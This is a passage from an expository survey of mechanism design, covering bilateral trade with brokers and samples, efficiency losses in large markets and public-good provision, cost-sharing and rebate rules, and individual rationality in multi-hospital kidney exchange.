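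When the buyer's value and the seller's cost have the same distribution, the designer needs to know very little about it. *Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (Hajiaghayi, Peng and Shin, 2026) compares mechanisms that use only one past value from each side. Without a broker, using one draw from the common distribution as the price gives exactly half the first-best gains from trade, and at least 3/4 of first-best welfare. To see why the gains are half, note that the cost, the price and the buyer's value are three independent draws from the same distribution, so the price falls above the cost and below the value one time in six. When it does, the gain is the gap between the highest and lowest of three draws, which averages 1.5 times the gap between two. Expected gains are therefore a quarter of the average gap between two draws. The first best trades half the time, so its expected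 gains are half that average gap.

A broker who draws two values, charges the buyer the higher one and pays the seller the lower one preserves at least 7/24 of the gains from trade and 2/3 of welfare. The broker keeps the difference between the two prices. Hajiaghayi and colleagues need hazard-rate conditions only to guarantee the broker a share of the best possible profit. If the only assumption is that the buyer's value is at least as likely as the seller's to exceed any threshold, the guaranteed share of the gains is 1/4 without a broker and about 1/8 with one.

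One sample is enough for these constant shares, but getting close to the second best takes more data. When values have no upper limit, *Sample Complexity of the Second-Best Bilateral Trade* (2026) uses the monotone hazard rate condition to bound the number of samples a designer needs to come within a given percentage of the second-best gains.

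## Does the loss shrink as more people take part?

With one buyer, one seller and uniform values, the best voluntary mechanism loses about 16 percent of the first-best gains. This loss nearly disappears as more people take part if the good is private, meaning only one person can use each unit. For a public good such as a village drain, which serves everyone once it exists, a larger group can instead lose nearly all of the possible welfare.

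### Markets for private goods

Suppose m buyers and m sellers trade in a *double auction*. Each trader names a price for one unit, and the auctioneer picks a single price at which supply equals demand. A buyer who understates their value may lower that price, but only until another trader's report sets it. If traders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighboring values are 1/(2m + 1) apart on average, which is 1/3 with one trader on each side and 1/25 with twelve. The possible saving shrinks as the market grows, while a buyer who understates too much can still miss a worthwhile purchase.

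Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989), in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, calculated the second best for markets of this kind. They compared it with a mechanism that fixes the price at 1/2 and selects at random among willing traders when the numbers of willing buyers and sellers differ.

| Traders on each side | Smallest gap between value and cost at which the last pair trades | Gains lost, second best | Gains lost, fixed price |
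|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 15.6% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 5.6% | 21.9% |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.7% | 16.1% |
| 12 | 0.04 | 0.2% | 12.6% |

The ratio of first-best to second-best gains falls from 1.19 with one trader on each side to 1.06 with two and 1.007 with six. With six or more traders on each side, the required gap almost equals the average distance between neighboring values.

Gresik and Satterthwaite prove that the share of gains lost under the second best shrinks at least as fast as ln m/m², and they conjecture that the true rate is 1/m². A rough argument for 1/m² is that only traders whose values lie within about 1/m of the price miss a sale, and there are few of them however large the market is. Each missed sale would have produced a gain of about 1/m, so the total loss is about 1/m. The total gains grow in proportion to m, so the share lost is about 1/m².

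A fixed price loses more because it ignores how much each person wants to trade. The gap between the numbers of willing buyers and sellers grows like √m, and random selection is as likely to exclude people with large gains as people with small ones. The share of gains lost therefore shrinks only like 1/√m.

The second-best mechanism is tailored to the distributions of values, and Gresik and Satterthwaite found it hard to imagine a real institution designed that way. A double auction has the same rules whatever the distributions. *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) showed that in any equilibrium of such an auction, traders misreport by an amount of order 1/m and the resulting inefficiency is of order 1/m². This is the rate that Gresik and Satterthwaite conjectured for the best possible mechanism. These results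 assume that values are independent and that each person trades one unit. The rates also don't determine how large the loss is in a small market with some other distribution.

### One mechanism for small and large markets

Some mechanisms do well only in large markets. McAfee's 1992 *trade reduction* rule finds all the worthwhile trades, cancels the least valuable one, and uses that pair's reported value and cost as prices for the rest. Suppose three buyers value the good at 10, 8 and 6, and three sellers have costs of 1, 3 and 5. All three trades are worthwhile and together gain 15. The rule cancels the trade between the buyer at 6 and the seller at 5, charges the other buyers 6 and pays the other sellers 5. The two remaining trades gain 14, of which the mechanism keeps 2.

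Nobody who trades can change the price they face, because it comes from someone who doesn't trade. The rule cancels the least valuable of the q worthwhile trades, which accounts for at most 1/q of the gains, so it secures at least 1 − 1/q of the first best. When q is 1, it cancels the only trade and all the gains are lost.

By contrast, a version of the random-offerer mechanism for many traders (Brustle, Cai, Wu and Zhao, 2017) achieves half of the second-best gains on average in any market. But with uniform values, it loses a constant share of the gains even when the market is very large.

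*The Best of Both Worlds* (Babaioff, Cai and colleagues, 2018) combines the reduction rule with the random-offerer mechanism. Simply switching between them according to the number of worthwhile trades would fail. When only one trade is worthwhile, the random-offerer mechanism may not pick the buyer with the highest value and the seller with the lowest cost. Someone whose trade the reduction rule would cancel could therefore misreport so that only one trade appeared worthwhile, and get to trade.

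Their mechanism therefore lets only the efficient pair bargain when there is one worthwhile trade. A coin toss decides which of the two makes the final offer. If the seller does, the mechanism reveals the other buyers' values and caps the asking price at the highest cost that would still have put that seller in the efficient pair. The rules for a buyer's offer mirror these.

The mechanism achieves at least a quarter of the second-best gains from trade on average in every market, and at least 1 − 1/q of the first-best gains whenever there are q worthwhile trades. Nobody regrets taking part, and the mechanism never runs a deficit.

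### Public goods

For a public good, the group must make one decision for everyone. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows how much they value a yes. They prove that, if these values are independent and mild conditions hold, the probability of an efficient yes goes to zero as the number of people grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that a yes is efficient.

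Suppose, for example, that each person's value for the drain is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the drain costs 0.2 per head. The average value is 0.5, so a large village should almost always build it.

As in bilateral trade, people keep an information rent, which here rises with their value at a rate equal to the chance that the village builds the drain. Let a be the average value per head in the cases where the village builds. With uniform values, the rents in those cases average 1 − a per head, which leaves a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1 to pay for the drain. This must be at least 0.2, so a must be at least 0.6. The village can therefore build only when its people's values are unusually high, and in a large group the average is almost never that far above 0.5.

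| Villagers | Chance that the drain is worth building | Chance that the village builds it under the second best | Welfare ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 71% | 1.07 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 33% | 2.3 |
| 30 | practically 100% | 7% | 10 |
| 100 | practically 100% | 0.07% | over 1,000 |

The welfare in these ratios is the villagers' total value minus the cost of the drain. If nobody could refuse to take part, the expected-externality mechanism would build the drain whenever it was worthwhile, so the whole loss comes from the participation guarantee.

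The theorem relies on one person's report rarely changing the decision. A person whose report does change it is called *pivotal*. Suppose 100 villagers build the drain if their average report is at least 0.5. Someone with a value of 0.9 who claims 0 lowers the total by 0.9, while the total of the other 99 reports typically varies by about 2.9 in either direction. The false report therefore stops the drain only about 12 percent of the time. This person will report truthfully only if they pay at most 0.9 × 12 percent, or about 0.11, more than someone who claims 0. With 10,000 villagers, that limit falls to about 0.011.

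In a group of n people, the chance that any one person is pivotal shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the number of contributors grows in proportion to n, so total contributions can grow only in proportion to √n. With uniform values, a voluntary mechanism can collect at most about 0.23√n in expectation. For 100 villagers, that is about 2.3 toward a drain that costs 20, and for 10,000 villagers, about 23 toward a drain that costs 2,000.

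In a market, traders are tempted to misreport because they can influence the price, so it helps if that influence fades as more people take part. Each trader's report still decides whether that trader gets the good. With a public good, influence over the decision is a person's only reason to report a high value, so once that influence fades, people won't pay more for reporting one.

### How the cost grows

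The theorem depends on the cost growing in proportion to the group. Hellwig showed in 2003 that if the total cost stays fixed, the second best approaches the first best as the group grows. In *Strength in Numbers*, Xi and Xie (2021) show that the boundary between the two results is a cost that grows like √n. If the cost grows faster than that, the chance of provision goes to zero. For costs that grow more slowly, they construct a mechanism that provides the good with a probability approaching one and covers the cost on average once the group is large enough.

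Their mechanism approves the project unless the total of the reported values falls more than a set margin below its expected level. If the project goes ahead, each person pays the lowest value they could have reported without stopping it, so honesty is a dominant strategy and nobody pays more than the project is worth to them. If the margin were very wide, the project would almost always go ahead, but it would raise little revenue because hardly anyone could stop it by reporting a lower value. A narrow margin would reject too many worthwhile projects. A margin that grows slightly faster than √n, but more slowly than √(n log n), avoids both problems. The designer needs to know only the average value, not the whole distribution.

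A large audience can therefore fund a radio broadcast, whose cost is fixed, much more easily than a large town can fund a drainage network, whose cost is proportional to the town's population.

The impossibility also assumes that values are independent. If they are correlated and the designer knows exactly how, the designer can use each person's report to check the others'. Xi and Xie cite Kosenok and Severinov (2008), who achieve efficiency for public goods this way. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, doubt that designers of large schemes could know in such detail what each person believes about each other person.

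Lehrer and Neeman study mechanisms that treat everyone's reports alike, in groups where people may know a lot about their neighbors' values but little about everyone else's beyond public information. They prove that the outcome stops depending on anyone's preferences as the group grows. If some people would lose from a change, a voluntary mechanism, which coerces no one, then ends up keeping the status quo.

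They illustrate this with research by Libecap and Wiggins on oil fields. Owners who drill into the same field can gain by running it as a single unit, and there was general agreement that this was efficient. Yet as late as 1975, as many as 60 percent of the fields in Oklahoma and 80 percent in Texas were not run entirely as single units. The case fits the theory, but slow and expensive negotiations could also explain it.

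*Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) obtains a similar result where each person places either a high or a low value on the good. Under the only mechanism that meets its robustness criterion, the probability that the good is provided goes to zero as the group grows, even if 99 percent of people have the high value.

### When nonpayers can be left out

A group can limit some public goods to people who pay. For example, one person's use of an online lecture course doesn't reduce anyone else's, but the organizer can refuse a password to anyone who doesn't pay. Each person's report then determines their own access, even if it has almost no effect on whether the course goes ahead.

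Suppose the drain in the earlier example were a service of this kind, still costing 0.2 per head of the whole population. A fee of about 0.28 would attract 72 percent of people and cover the cost. The loss would be the value of the service to the other 28 percent, who could have used it at no extra cost. In a large group, the welfare ratio would be about 1.15 instead of growing without limit. *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman, 2004) shows that, in large groups, a fixed quantity of the good with fixed user fees is generally close to the optimal mechanism.

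Fang and Norman (2008), in *Optimal Provision of Multiple Excludable Public Goods*, find that, under a regularity condition, selling several such goods as a bundle reduces exclusion further. In large groups, bundling can also raise the chance of provision from zero to one for goods worth providing.

*On Cost Sharing in the Provision of a Binary and Excludable Public Good* (Massó, Nicolò and colleagues, 2015) studies the worst-case welfare loss when honesty is a dominant strategy, no user pays more than their value, and the payments cover a fixed cost of 1. A natural rule is *equal cost sharing*, which serves the largest group whose members are all willing to pay an equal share of the cost. Suppose three people have values just below 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Nobody would pay 1, only one person would pay 1/2, and only two would pay 1/3, so the rule provides nothing. Serving all three would have created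 a total value of almost 11/6 at a cost of 1, so the welfare loss is almost 5/6.

For n people, the largest welfare loss under equal cost sharing is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n times the cost. This sum grows like the logarithm of n and is about 1.9 for ten people and 4.2 for a hundred. The loss per person shrinks, from 0.19 times the cost with ten people to 0.04 with a hundred. These figures measure the difference between the best possible welfare and the welfare the rule produces. The ratio between the two has no upper limit, because the rule produces zero welfare in these worst cases.

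For two people, Massó and colleagues prove that no rule meeting their conditions has a worst-case loss below 1/2. A rule with a smaller loss would have to serve both people when one person's value was just below 1 and the other's was just below 1/2, because neither could cover the cost alone. The person with the lower value would pay less than 1/2, whichever of the two that was. If both values were just below 1, each person could be charged no more than they would pay by claiming the lower value, or they would have a reason to lie. Both would then pay less than 1/2, and the payments wouldn't cover the cost.

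For three people, fees that differ slightly from equal cost shares reduce the worst-case loss from 5/6 to 4/5. But this rule sometimes serves one person while excluding another with a higher value, and it can drop a user after everyone's value has risen. Massó and colleagues prove that equal cost sharing has the smallest worst-case loss, for any number of people, among the rules that avoid at least one of these two defects.

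### Handing out identical objects

Massó and colleagues measure losses against the first best, so their figures combine the loss from the participation guarantee with the losses from the honesty and budget requirements. Moulin (2007), in *Strategy-proof assignment with a vanishing budget surplus*, separates them. In his model, n people each want one of p identical objects, with p less than n. The mechanism must make honesty a dominant strategy, give the objects to the people who value them most, and use no outside money. Any money it collects and cannot return is waste, which Moulin measures as a share of the total value of the assigned objects. He finds the smallest worst-case waste such a mechanism can achieve, both with and without a guarantee that nobody ends up with a net loss.

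Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. With the guarantee, the smallest worst-case loss is

C(n−1, p) / [C(n−1, p) + C(n−1, p+1) + … + C(n−1, n−1)].

Without it, the numerator is the same, but for two or more objects the denominator has an extra term,

(n/p) · [C(n−2, 0) + … + C(n−2, p−2)].

The table gives the results for six people.

| Objects | Smallest worst-case loss without the guarantee | With the guarantee |
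|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 34% | 38% |
| 3 | 38% | 63% |
| 4 | 22% | 83% |
| 5 | 5% | 100% |

The guarantee makes no difference when there is one object and does the most damage when there are almost enough objects for everyone. These mechanisms start from an auction in which each winner pays the highest losing bid. To reduce waste, they give people rebates, but each person's rebate cannot depend on that person's own report.

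With six people and five objects, the price is the lowest of the six values. Whatever five of them report, the sixth might have a value of 0, in which case the auction raises no money for rebates. Under the guarantee, no rebate can be negative, so all of them must then be 0. Since the sixth person's rebate depends only on the other five reports, it must be 0 whatever the sixth person reports. If all six people have the same value, the winners pay everything the objects are worth to them, and all of that money is wasted.

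Without the guarantee, some rebates can be negative, and that money can fund other rebates. With three people and two objects, the best rule gives each person a rebate of three fifths of the lower of the other two people's values minus one fifth of the higher. This cuts the worst-case loss from 100 to 40 percent. But if the values are 1, 0 and 0, the two people with value 0 each pay 1/5 and get nothing they value.

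Under the guarantee, the worst-case loss shrinks as more people take part only when objects are scarce. If there are enough objects for a fixed share of the group below one half, the loss shrinks exponentially with or without the guarantee. At one half, the loss for n people is about 1.6/√n with the guarantee and 0.8/√n without it. At three quarters, the loss still shrinks exponentially without the guarantee, but with it the loss stays at two thirds or more, however large the group.

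Typical losses can be much smaller. Suppose 100 people with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 share 75 objects, and each person gets back three quarters of the price the auction would have reached without them. No rebate is negative, so the guarantee still holds, and the rebates never exceed what the auction raises. The expected waste is about 0.56, or 1.2 percent of the total value of about 47.

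The worst case also improves if the mechanism doesn't always have to give the objects to the people who value them most. Moulin describes a rule that gives one object, along with all the money from an auction of the rest, to a person chosen in advance. Nobody loses by taking part and no money goes to waste. At worst, the chosen person has no use for the object, which loses 1/p of the possible value, or 1.3 percent with 75 objects. The rule treats people unequally, since the chosen person collects the auction money however much they value the object.

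## How far apart are the worst case and the typical case in kidney exchange?

The mechanisms of the last two sections relied on payments, which kidney exchange can't use because almost every country forbids paying for organs. Many patients with kidney failure have a relative or friend who would give them a kidney but has an incompatible blood or tissue type. Two such patient–donor pairs can swap, with each donor giving to the other pair's patient, and three or more pairs can do the same in a ring. Surgeons do all the operations in a ring at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. A three-way exchange therefore needs six operating rooms, and programs usually allow at most three pairs in a ring.

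A clearinghouse that pools pairs from many hospitals can find exchanges that no hospital could find among its own patients. But hospitals choose which pairs to enter, so *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2014) treats the hospitals as the participants. A hospital's utility is the number of its own patients who receive a kidney, and social welfare is the total number of transplants. By default, a hospital matches its patients internally, so individual rationality requires the clearinghouse to match at least as many of each hospital's patients as that hospital could match alone.

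This guarantee covers how many transplants a hospital gets, not which patients get them, so a patient the hospital could have matched may still go without. Ashlagi and Roth's favorable results also hold for a stricter version, which protects every patient in the set the hospital could have matched.

### Two transplants instead of three

Suppose North hospital has two pairs, N1 and N2, who can swap with each other. South hospital has S1 and S2, who cannot. N1's donor can also give to S1's patient, S1's donor to S2's patient, and S2's donor to N1's patient. This ring produces three transplants, but only one is for a North patient, and North could have done two on its own. Under the guarantee, the clearinghouse must let N1 and N2 swap. That leaves S1 and S2 with no one to swap with, so the total is two and the welfare ratio is 1.5.

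A lottery does not help. North gets two transplants from its own swap and one from the ring, so any chance of choosing the ring gives North fewer than two on average. The law also prohibits the kind of payment that solved the problem for Ana and Ben.

### The worst case

Let k be the largest number of pairs that an exchange may include. Ashlagi and Roth prove that, when k is at least 3, the best allocation under the guarantee can fall to 1/(k − 1) of the full optimum but no lower. The worst case is therefore half the optimum when exchanges can include up to three pairs, and a third when they can include up to four.

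It cannot be worse because we can start with every hospital's best internal exchanges, then repeatedly look for an allocation that matches all the pairs already matched and at least one more, even if some of them change partners. When the search ends, every hospital still has at least as many transplants as it could arrange alone.

Every exchange in the optimum must share a pair with some exchange in the final allocation, since otherwise the search could have added it. In the worst case for a ring of l pairs in the final allocation, several exchanges from the optimum each include one pair from the ring and k − 1 pairs that the final allocation leaves out. These exchanges cannot cover all l pairs of the ring, because the search could then have replaced the ring with them, keeping all l pairs and adding others. So there are at most l − 1 such exchanges, with (l − 1)k pairs in total, compared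 with l in the ring. The ratio (l − 1)k/l is largest when l equals k, where it is k − 1.

This limit is reached with k = 3 when one hospital has three pairs that can form a ring of their own, and two of those pairs could each join a different ring with two pairs from elsewhere. The optimum uses those two rings and produces six transplants, two of them for the hospital's patients. Because the hospital could get three alone, the guarantee forces its internal ring, and the total drops to three. The hospital's patients receive one more transplant, and patients elsewhere receive four fewer.

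If the program allows only two-way exchanges, the guarantee never reduces the total. Whenever a larger set of swaps exists, some rearrangement still matches every pair already matched and adds two more. For example, if N1 and N2 are swapping with each other, but N1 could swap with S1 and N2 with S2, changing partners raises the total from two to four and North keeps both its transplants. The search therefore always ends at the largest total possible with two-way exchanges. But in the example with the three-way ring, the two-way limit would itself have lost the third transplant.

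### Simulated pools

The worst case requires one hospital to have exactly the pairs that link several large exchanges. To see how often something like this happens, Ashlagi and Roth simulated pools of patients and donors with blood types and tissue sensitivities drawn from US data. They discarded compatible pairs, who would not need an exchange, and kept generating pairs until hospitals had ten incompatible pairs each on average. They computed the maximum number of transplants with and without the guarantee, allowing exchanges of up to three pairs, and averaged over 500 trials.

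| Hospitals | Transplants without the guarantee | Transplants with it | Welfare ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.07 | 6.91 | 1.023 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 17.02 | 1.024 |
| 8 | 40.04 | 39.35 | 1.018 |
| 12 | 64.19 | 63.44 | 1.012 |
| 16 | 88.81 | 88.08 | 1.008 |

The guarantee reduced the number of transplants by less than one on average in every case. As the number of hospitals rose from 8 to 16, total transplants more than doubled, while the average loss stayed between 0.7 and 0.9. The typical-case ratio is therefore about 1.01 to 1.02, compared with 2 in the worst case.

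### Why large pools lose so little

The reason is mostly blood types. Type O donors can give to anyone, but type O patients can receive only from type O donors. Type AB patients can receive from anyone, and type A or B patients can receive from their own type or from O. An A-O pair has a type A patient and a type O donor. It offers a more widely usable kidney than the one it needs, while an O-A pair offers a less widely usable one. Most type A patients with a type O donor are compatible with that donor and never join the pool, so O-A pairs greatly outnumber A-O pairs, and many O-A patients will go unmatched whatever the clearinghouse does.

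This surplus lets the clearinghouse satisfy hospitals without losing any transplants. An A-O pair can swap with any one of many O-A pairs, and each choice produces two transplants. The clearinghouse can therefore pick O-A pairs from hospitals it owes a transplant. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, point out that this lets transplants serve as a currency between hospitals, where money cannot be used.

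The main exception is the AB-O pair. In a large pool, the best use of one is a three-way exchange with an O-A pair and an A-AB pair. But a hospital that has both an AB-O pair and an O-AB pair can swap them internally, and the guarantee may force the clearinghouse to honor that swap, which yields two transplants instead of three. AB-O pairs make up only about 1 percent of the pool, and each reduces the total by at most one transplant.

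Ashlagi and Roth's large-pool theorem shows that, as the number of pairs grows, the probability tends to 1 that some individually rational allocation, using exchanges of at most three pairs, falls short of the optimum by no more than about 1 percent of the pairs in the pool. In the largest simulation, about 55 percent of the pairs received a transplant, so 1 percent of pairs would be nearly 2 percent of transplants. The patients who gain from the internal swaps are O-AB patients, all of whom the efficient allocation would have left without a kidney.

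The theorem assumes that no hospital is too large, meaning that on average a hospital's internal exchanges match fewer pairs of each hard-to-match type than the hospital has of the complementary type. For example, they must match fewer O-B pairs than the hospital has B-O pairs. A ring of A-O, O-B and B-A pairs matches an O-B patient without using a B-O pair. If hospitals had many such rings, their combined claims for O-B patients could exceed the supply of B-O pairs. In simulations, the condition held for hospital sizes up to at least 70 pairs. In the two large US programs that Ashlagi and Roth checked, no hospital had entered more than ten pairs in a month.

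They also assume that type O is the most common blood type, followed by A, B and AB, and that O is less than 1.5 times as common as A. In the US, 48 percent of people have type O and 34 percent have type A, a ratio of 1.4. They say that dropping the 1.5 limit would change the details of the efficient allocation but not the result about the guarantee. Finally, they assume that the average patient is tissue-compatible with more than half of donors.

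*Design and analysis of multi-hospital kidney exchange mechanisms using random graphs* (Toulis and Parkes, 2015) considers hospitals that grow in size while their number stays fixed. The expected benefit of pooling then grows only with the square root of the number of pairs in each hospital, so it shrinks as a share of all transplants. The guarantee loses little in this setting too, but mainly because each hospital could do nearly as well alone.

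### Any pool, with owners chosen at random

Both results depend on a model of which pairs are compatible. Blum, Caragiannis and colleagues (2017), in *Opting Into Optimal Matchings*, drop that model. They allow any pattern of compatibility, including the worst, and randomize only which hospital owns each pair. Each pair belongs to hospital i with probability p_i, independently of the other pairs. They reason that a pair's medical compatibility does not affect which hospital it is likely to belong to.

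In the six-against-three example, suppose each pair belongs to one of two hospitals, independently and with equal probability. Each hospital then expects three of the six transplants in the optimum. To use one of the three rings alone, a hospital has to own all three of its pairs, which has probability 1/8. Three rings of three transplants each therefore give it at most 3 × 3 × 1/8 = 9/8 internal transplants on average. In a pool made of many copies of this example, both hospitals are very likely to get more transplants in the optimum than alone.

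Blum and colleagues prove that something close to this holds for every pool. For any optimal allocation with N transplants, with high probability, no hospital could gain more by leaving than on the order of √N transplants, multiplied by a factor that grows very slowly with the number of hospitals. The possible gain as a share of N therefore shrinks like 1/√N.

The proof first shows that a hospital with share p can match, on average, at most a share p of the optimum on its own. Suppose 1/p is a whole number, and imagine 1/p hospitals, each with share p. They all have the same expected number of internal transplants, and their internal exchanges together form one legal allocation, so the total cannot exceed the optimum. Each hospital's expected number is therefore at most p times the optimum, which is also the average number of its patients matched in the optimal allocation. The proof then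 shows that the actual numbers are both unlikely to differ from their averages by more than the order of √N.

The square root cannot be improved. Suppose 100 pairs are hubs, and each hub can swap with any of a large number of other pairs that cannot swap among themselves. An optimal allocation chooses one partner for each hub, which produces 200 transplants. A hospital that on average owns half of all pairs might, by luck, own 55 of the hubs. On its own, it could find a partner for nearly every one and get about 110 transplants. The chosen allocation includes its 55 hubs and about 50 partners that belong to it, so it gets about 105.

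The first step restricts hospital shares. For two-way exchanges, each hospital's share p_i can be at most one half. If exchanges can include more than two pairs, Blum and colleagues need every 1/p_i to be a whole number, which covers hospitals of equal size, though they conjecture that shares up to one half would be enough. A hospital with a larger share can get more transplants by matching its own pairs. Suppose a pool is made of separate groups of three mutually compatible pairs, so an optimal allocation matches two pairs in each group. A hospital that owns 80 percent of pairs expects 1.6 transplants per group from an allocation chosen without regard to ownership. Alone, it gets two whenever it owns at least two pairs of the group, which happens 89.6 percent of the time, for an average of 1.79.

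The theorem is informative only for very large pools. With the constants in its proof, and assuming ten equal hospitals, three-way exchanges and 95 percent confidence, the bound on what a hospital could gain by leaving is about 18√N. This exceeds the hospital's whole share of N/10 until N reaches about 33,000, and US exchanges produce only about 800 transplants a year. The constants are probably far from the best possible, but the simulations are better evidence for pools of realistic size.

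The same method gives a mechanism that keeps the guarantee in full. The clearinghouse computes an optimal allocation and lets any hospital leave if it prefers to work alone. For hospitals of equal size, the loss is again on the order of √N times the number of hospitals. In one example with two hospitals and three-way exchanges, every individually rational allocation has a loss of at least that order.

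These results cover exchanges of bounded length. Other exchanges are *chains*, which begin with an altruistic donor who has no patient of their own. That donor gives to a patient, whose donor gives to the next patient, and so on. If a donor backs out, no pair has given a kidney without receiving one. The operations therefore need not be simultaneous, and a chain can be long. *Incentive-Compatible Kidney Exchange in a Slightly Semi-Random Model* (2021) shows that chains can make the loss large again. In its examples, any mechanism that leaves the altruistic donor's hospital with little to gain by dropping out will, with constant probability, fall short of the optimum by a number of transplants proportional to the size of the pool. Adding random compatibilities between pairs does not remove the gap.

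### Pools full of hard-to-match patients

Some patients have antibodies against the tissue of most donors. Doctors call these patients *highly sensitized* and measure sensitization as the percentage of donors whose kidney a patient would reject. Ashlagi and Roth cite an average of 11 percent to support their assumption on tissue types. Agarwal and colleagues find an average of 48.8 percent among the pairs that US hospitals registered between 2012 and 2014 with the National Kidney Registry, the largest US platform.

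This weakens the large-pool theorem more than its formal assumption suggests. The theorem assumes that the chance of two people having compatible tissue stays fixed as the pool grows. In a large enough pool, the network is then so dense that every patient has many possible donors, and blood types alone determine the outcome. In a real pool, a highly sensitized patient may be compatible with one donor or none. Ashlagi and Roth say that their dense networks do not approximate the sparser ones seen in practice. *The Need for (long) Chains in Kidney Exchange* (2011) shows that long chains can add many transplants in such sparse pools, whereas no exchange longer than three-way is needed in the dense model.

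Blum and colleagues avoid this objection because their theorem holds for any network, sparse or dense. But it assumes random ownership, which is more plausible for hospitals in one country than for countries with different blood-type distributions. The assumption is also less plausible if hospitals have already removed the pairs they could match themselves from the pool.

That removal is one cause of the sparseness, according to Ashlagi and Roth. If a guarantee persuaded hospitals to enter all their pairs, the pool would look more like the one in Ashlagi and Roth's model. The 2025 survey *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* reports that the loss from individual rationality is typically low, but it bases this on Ashlagi and Roth's work, so it adds no separate measurement on real pools.

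### What withholding costs

Without the guarantee, hospitals have a reason to withhold the pairs that are easiest to match. Ashlagi and Roth simulated a clearinghouse that picks an optimal allocation at random, without regard to which hospital each pair came from. A hospital did better by withholding the pairs it could match internally, and its advantage grew when the others withheld too. When all 16 hospitals did so, the total number of transplants, including internal ones, fell from 88.81 to 76.89. That loss of 11.92 is about 16 times the 0.73 that would have been lost under the guarantee. With 10 hospitals, withholding lowered the total by 15 percent, from 52.44 to 44.79.

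The comparison assumes that the guarantee would stop hospitals from withholding pairs, but it might not. Suppose a hospital has one A-O pair and two O-A pairs, and the A-O pair can swap with either of the others. The hospital can enter only its O-A pairs, and if the clearinghouse matches one of them, it can match the other internally with the A-O pair. Ashlagi and Roth report an earlier proof by Roth, Sönmez and Ünver that, even with only two-way exchanges, no individually rational mechanism can both make full reporting a dominant strategy and always choose an allocation that cannot be improved. They add that an individually rational mechanism that makes full reporting a dominant strategy cannot guarantee more than half of the optimum, or 7/8 if it uses lotteries.

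Their *bonus mechanism* relies on averages over random pools instead. A lottery decides which O-A pairs get a match. First, each hospital gets as many places as it could have filled internally. The lottery then assigns the remaining places, and a hospital keeps all its tickets, even for pairs that already have a place. In their example, four other O-A pairs and two other A-O pairs compete with this hospital's pairs. The hospital expects 2.60 transplants if it reports its A-O pair and 2.53 if it hides the pair. In large pools with hospitals of moderate size, full reporting is approximately each hospital's best choice when the others also report fully. The loss is again at most about 1 percent of pairs.

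### Evidence from US hospitals

Agarwal and colleagues studied every kidney transplant in the United States from 2008 to late 2014. They found that 62 percent of exchange transplants took place within a single hospital and outside the three national platforms. Many of these used kidneys poorly. In these exchanges, 22.8 percent of type O donors gave to patients who were not type O, compared with 6.5 percent on the National Kidney Registry. About half of the registry's transplants from type O donors to other blood types went to highly sensitized patients who might have had no other match, but almost none of the hospitals' did.

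To estimate how many transplants the country lost, they simulated the registry's matching procedure for pools of different sizes. A pool with 9 donors a year, the estimated scale of the median hospital, produces 0.16 transplants per donor, compared with 0.51 at the registry's scale. If every exchange had taken place at the registry's efficiency, the country would have gained about 500 transplants a year on top of the 800 it had, or at least 240 under conservative assumptions. The welfare ratio is therefore 1.3 to 1.6, far above any ratio in the simulations of the guarantee.

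Part of this loss fits the theory closely. A hospital with two easy-to-match pairs, such as two A-O pairs, may be able to match them with each other and get two transplants. If it enters them on the registry, each has about a 0.8 chance of a match, so the hospital expects only 1.6 transplants. But the two pairs would add just under three transplants to the registry's total, so the registry could guarantee the hospital its two and still provide more transplants to other hospitals' patients.

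But other causes contribute to the loss, and the guarantee would not remove them. Only 41 percent of the hospitals that performed exchanges used the registry at all. Small hospitals were the least likely to use it, although they have the fewest internal matches to protect. The 96 hospitals that stayed out of the registry account for nearly half of the estimated loss. Agarwal and colleagues attribute much of this to costs. A hospital pays the registry about $10,000 a year and $4,000 per transplant, and covers the extra testing and administration, while most of the benefit goes to patients and insurers. The 500 lost transplants are therefore an estimate of the loss from fragmentation. The missing guarantee explains part of that loss, but nobody has measured how much.

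They also doubt that individual rationality is the right target. Under current rules, a hospital's reward for entering a pair is that pair's chance of a match. An efficient reward would equal the number of transplants the pair adds to the system. Among pairs with low sensitization, they estimate that an easy-to-match pair adds 1.34 transplants and a hard-to-match pair adds about 0.05, though the hard-to-match pair still has a 36 percent chance of a match. They propose a points system in which hospitals earn the transplants their pairs add and spend a point for every transplant they receive. Ashlagi and Roth's mechanism considers one pool at one moment, so its rewards can differ from the efficient ones in a program that pairs join and leave every week.

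### National and cross-border programs

As of 2019, the large US platforms maximized a weighted number of transplants and mostly ignored which hospital had entered each pair. Most did reward a hospital for entering an altruistic donor, by providing a transplant for one of its patients who had no donor. The registry later began experimenting with rewards for entering easy-to-match pairs. Some clearinghouses had given extra weight to internal exchanges, but Ashlagi and Roth note that this doesn't guarantee a hospital its internal transplants or put those pairs to their best use.

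The same problem arises between countries. *Game theoretical analysis of Kidney Exchange Programs* (2019) lists an exchange between the Czech Republic and Austria, the Scandiatransplant program, the South Alliance for Transplant, and a joint program that Australia and New Zealand announced in September 2019. The European Commission has since supported a European Kidney Paired Exchange Programme. *Complexity and Manipulation of International Kidney Exchange Programmes with Country-Specific Parameters* (2025) cites that programme in its study of programs whose members follow their own rules.

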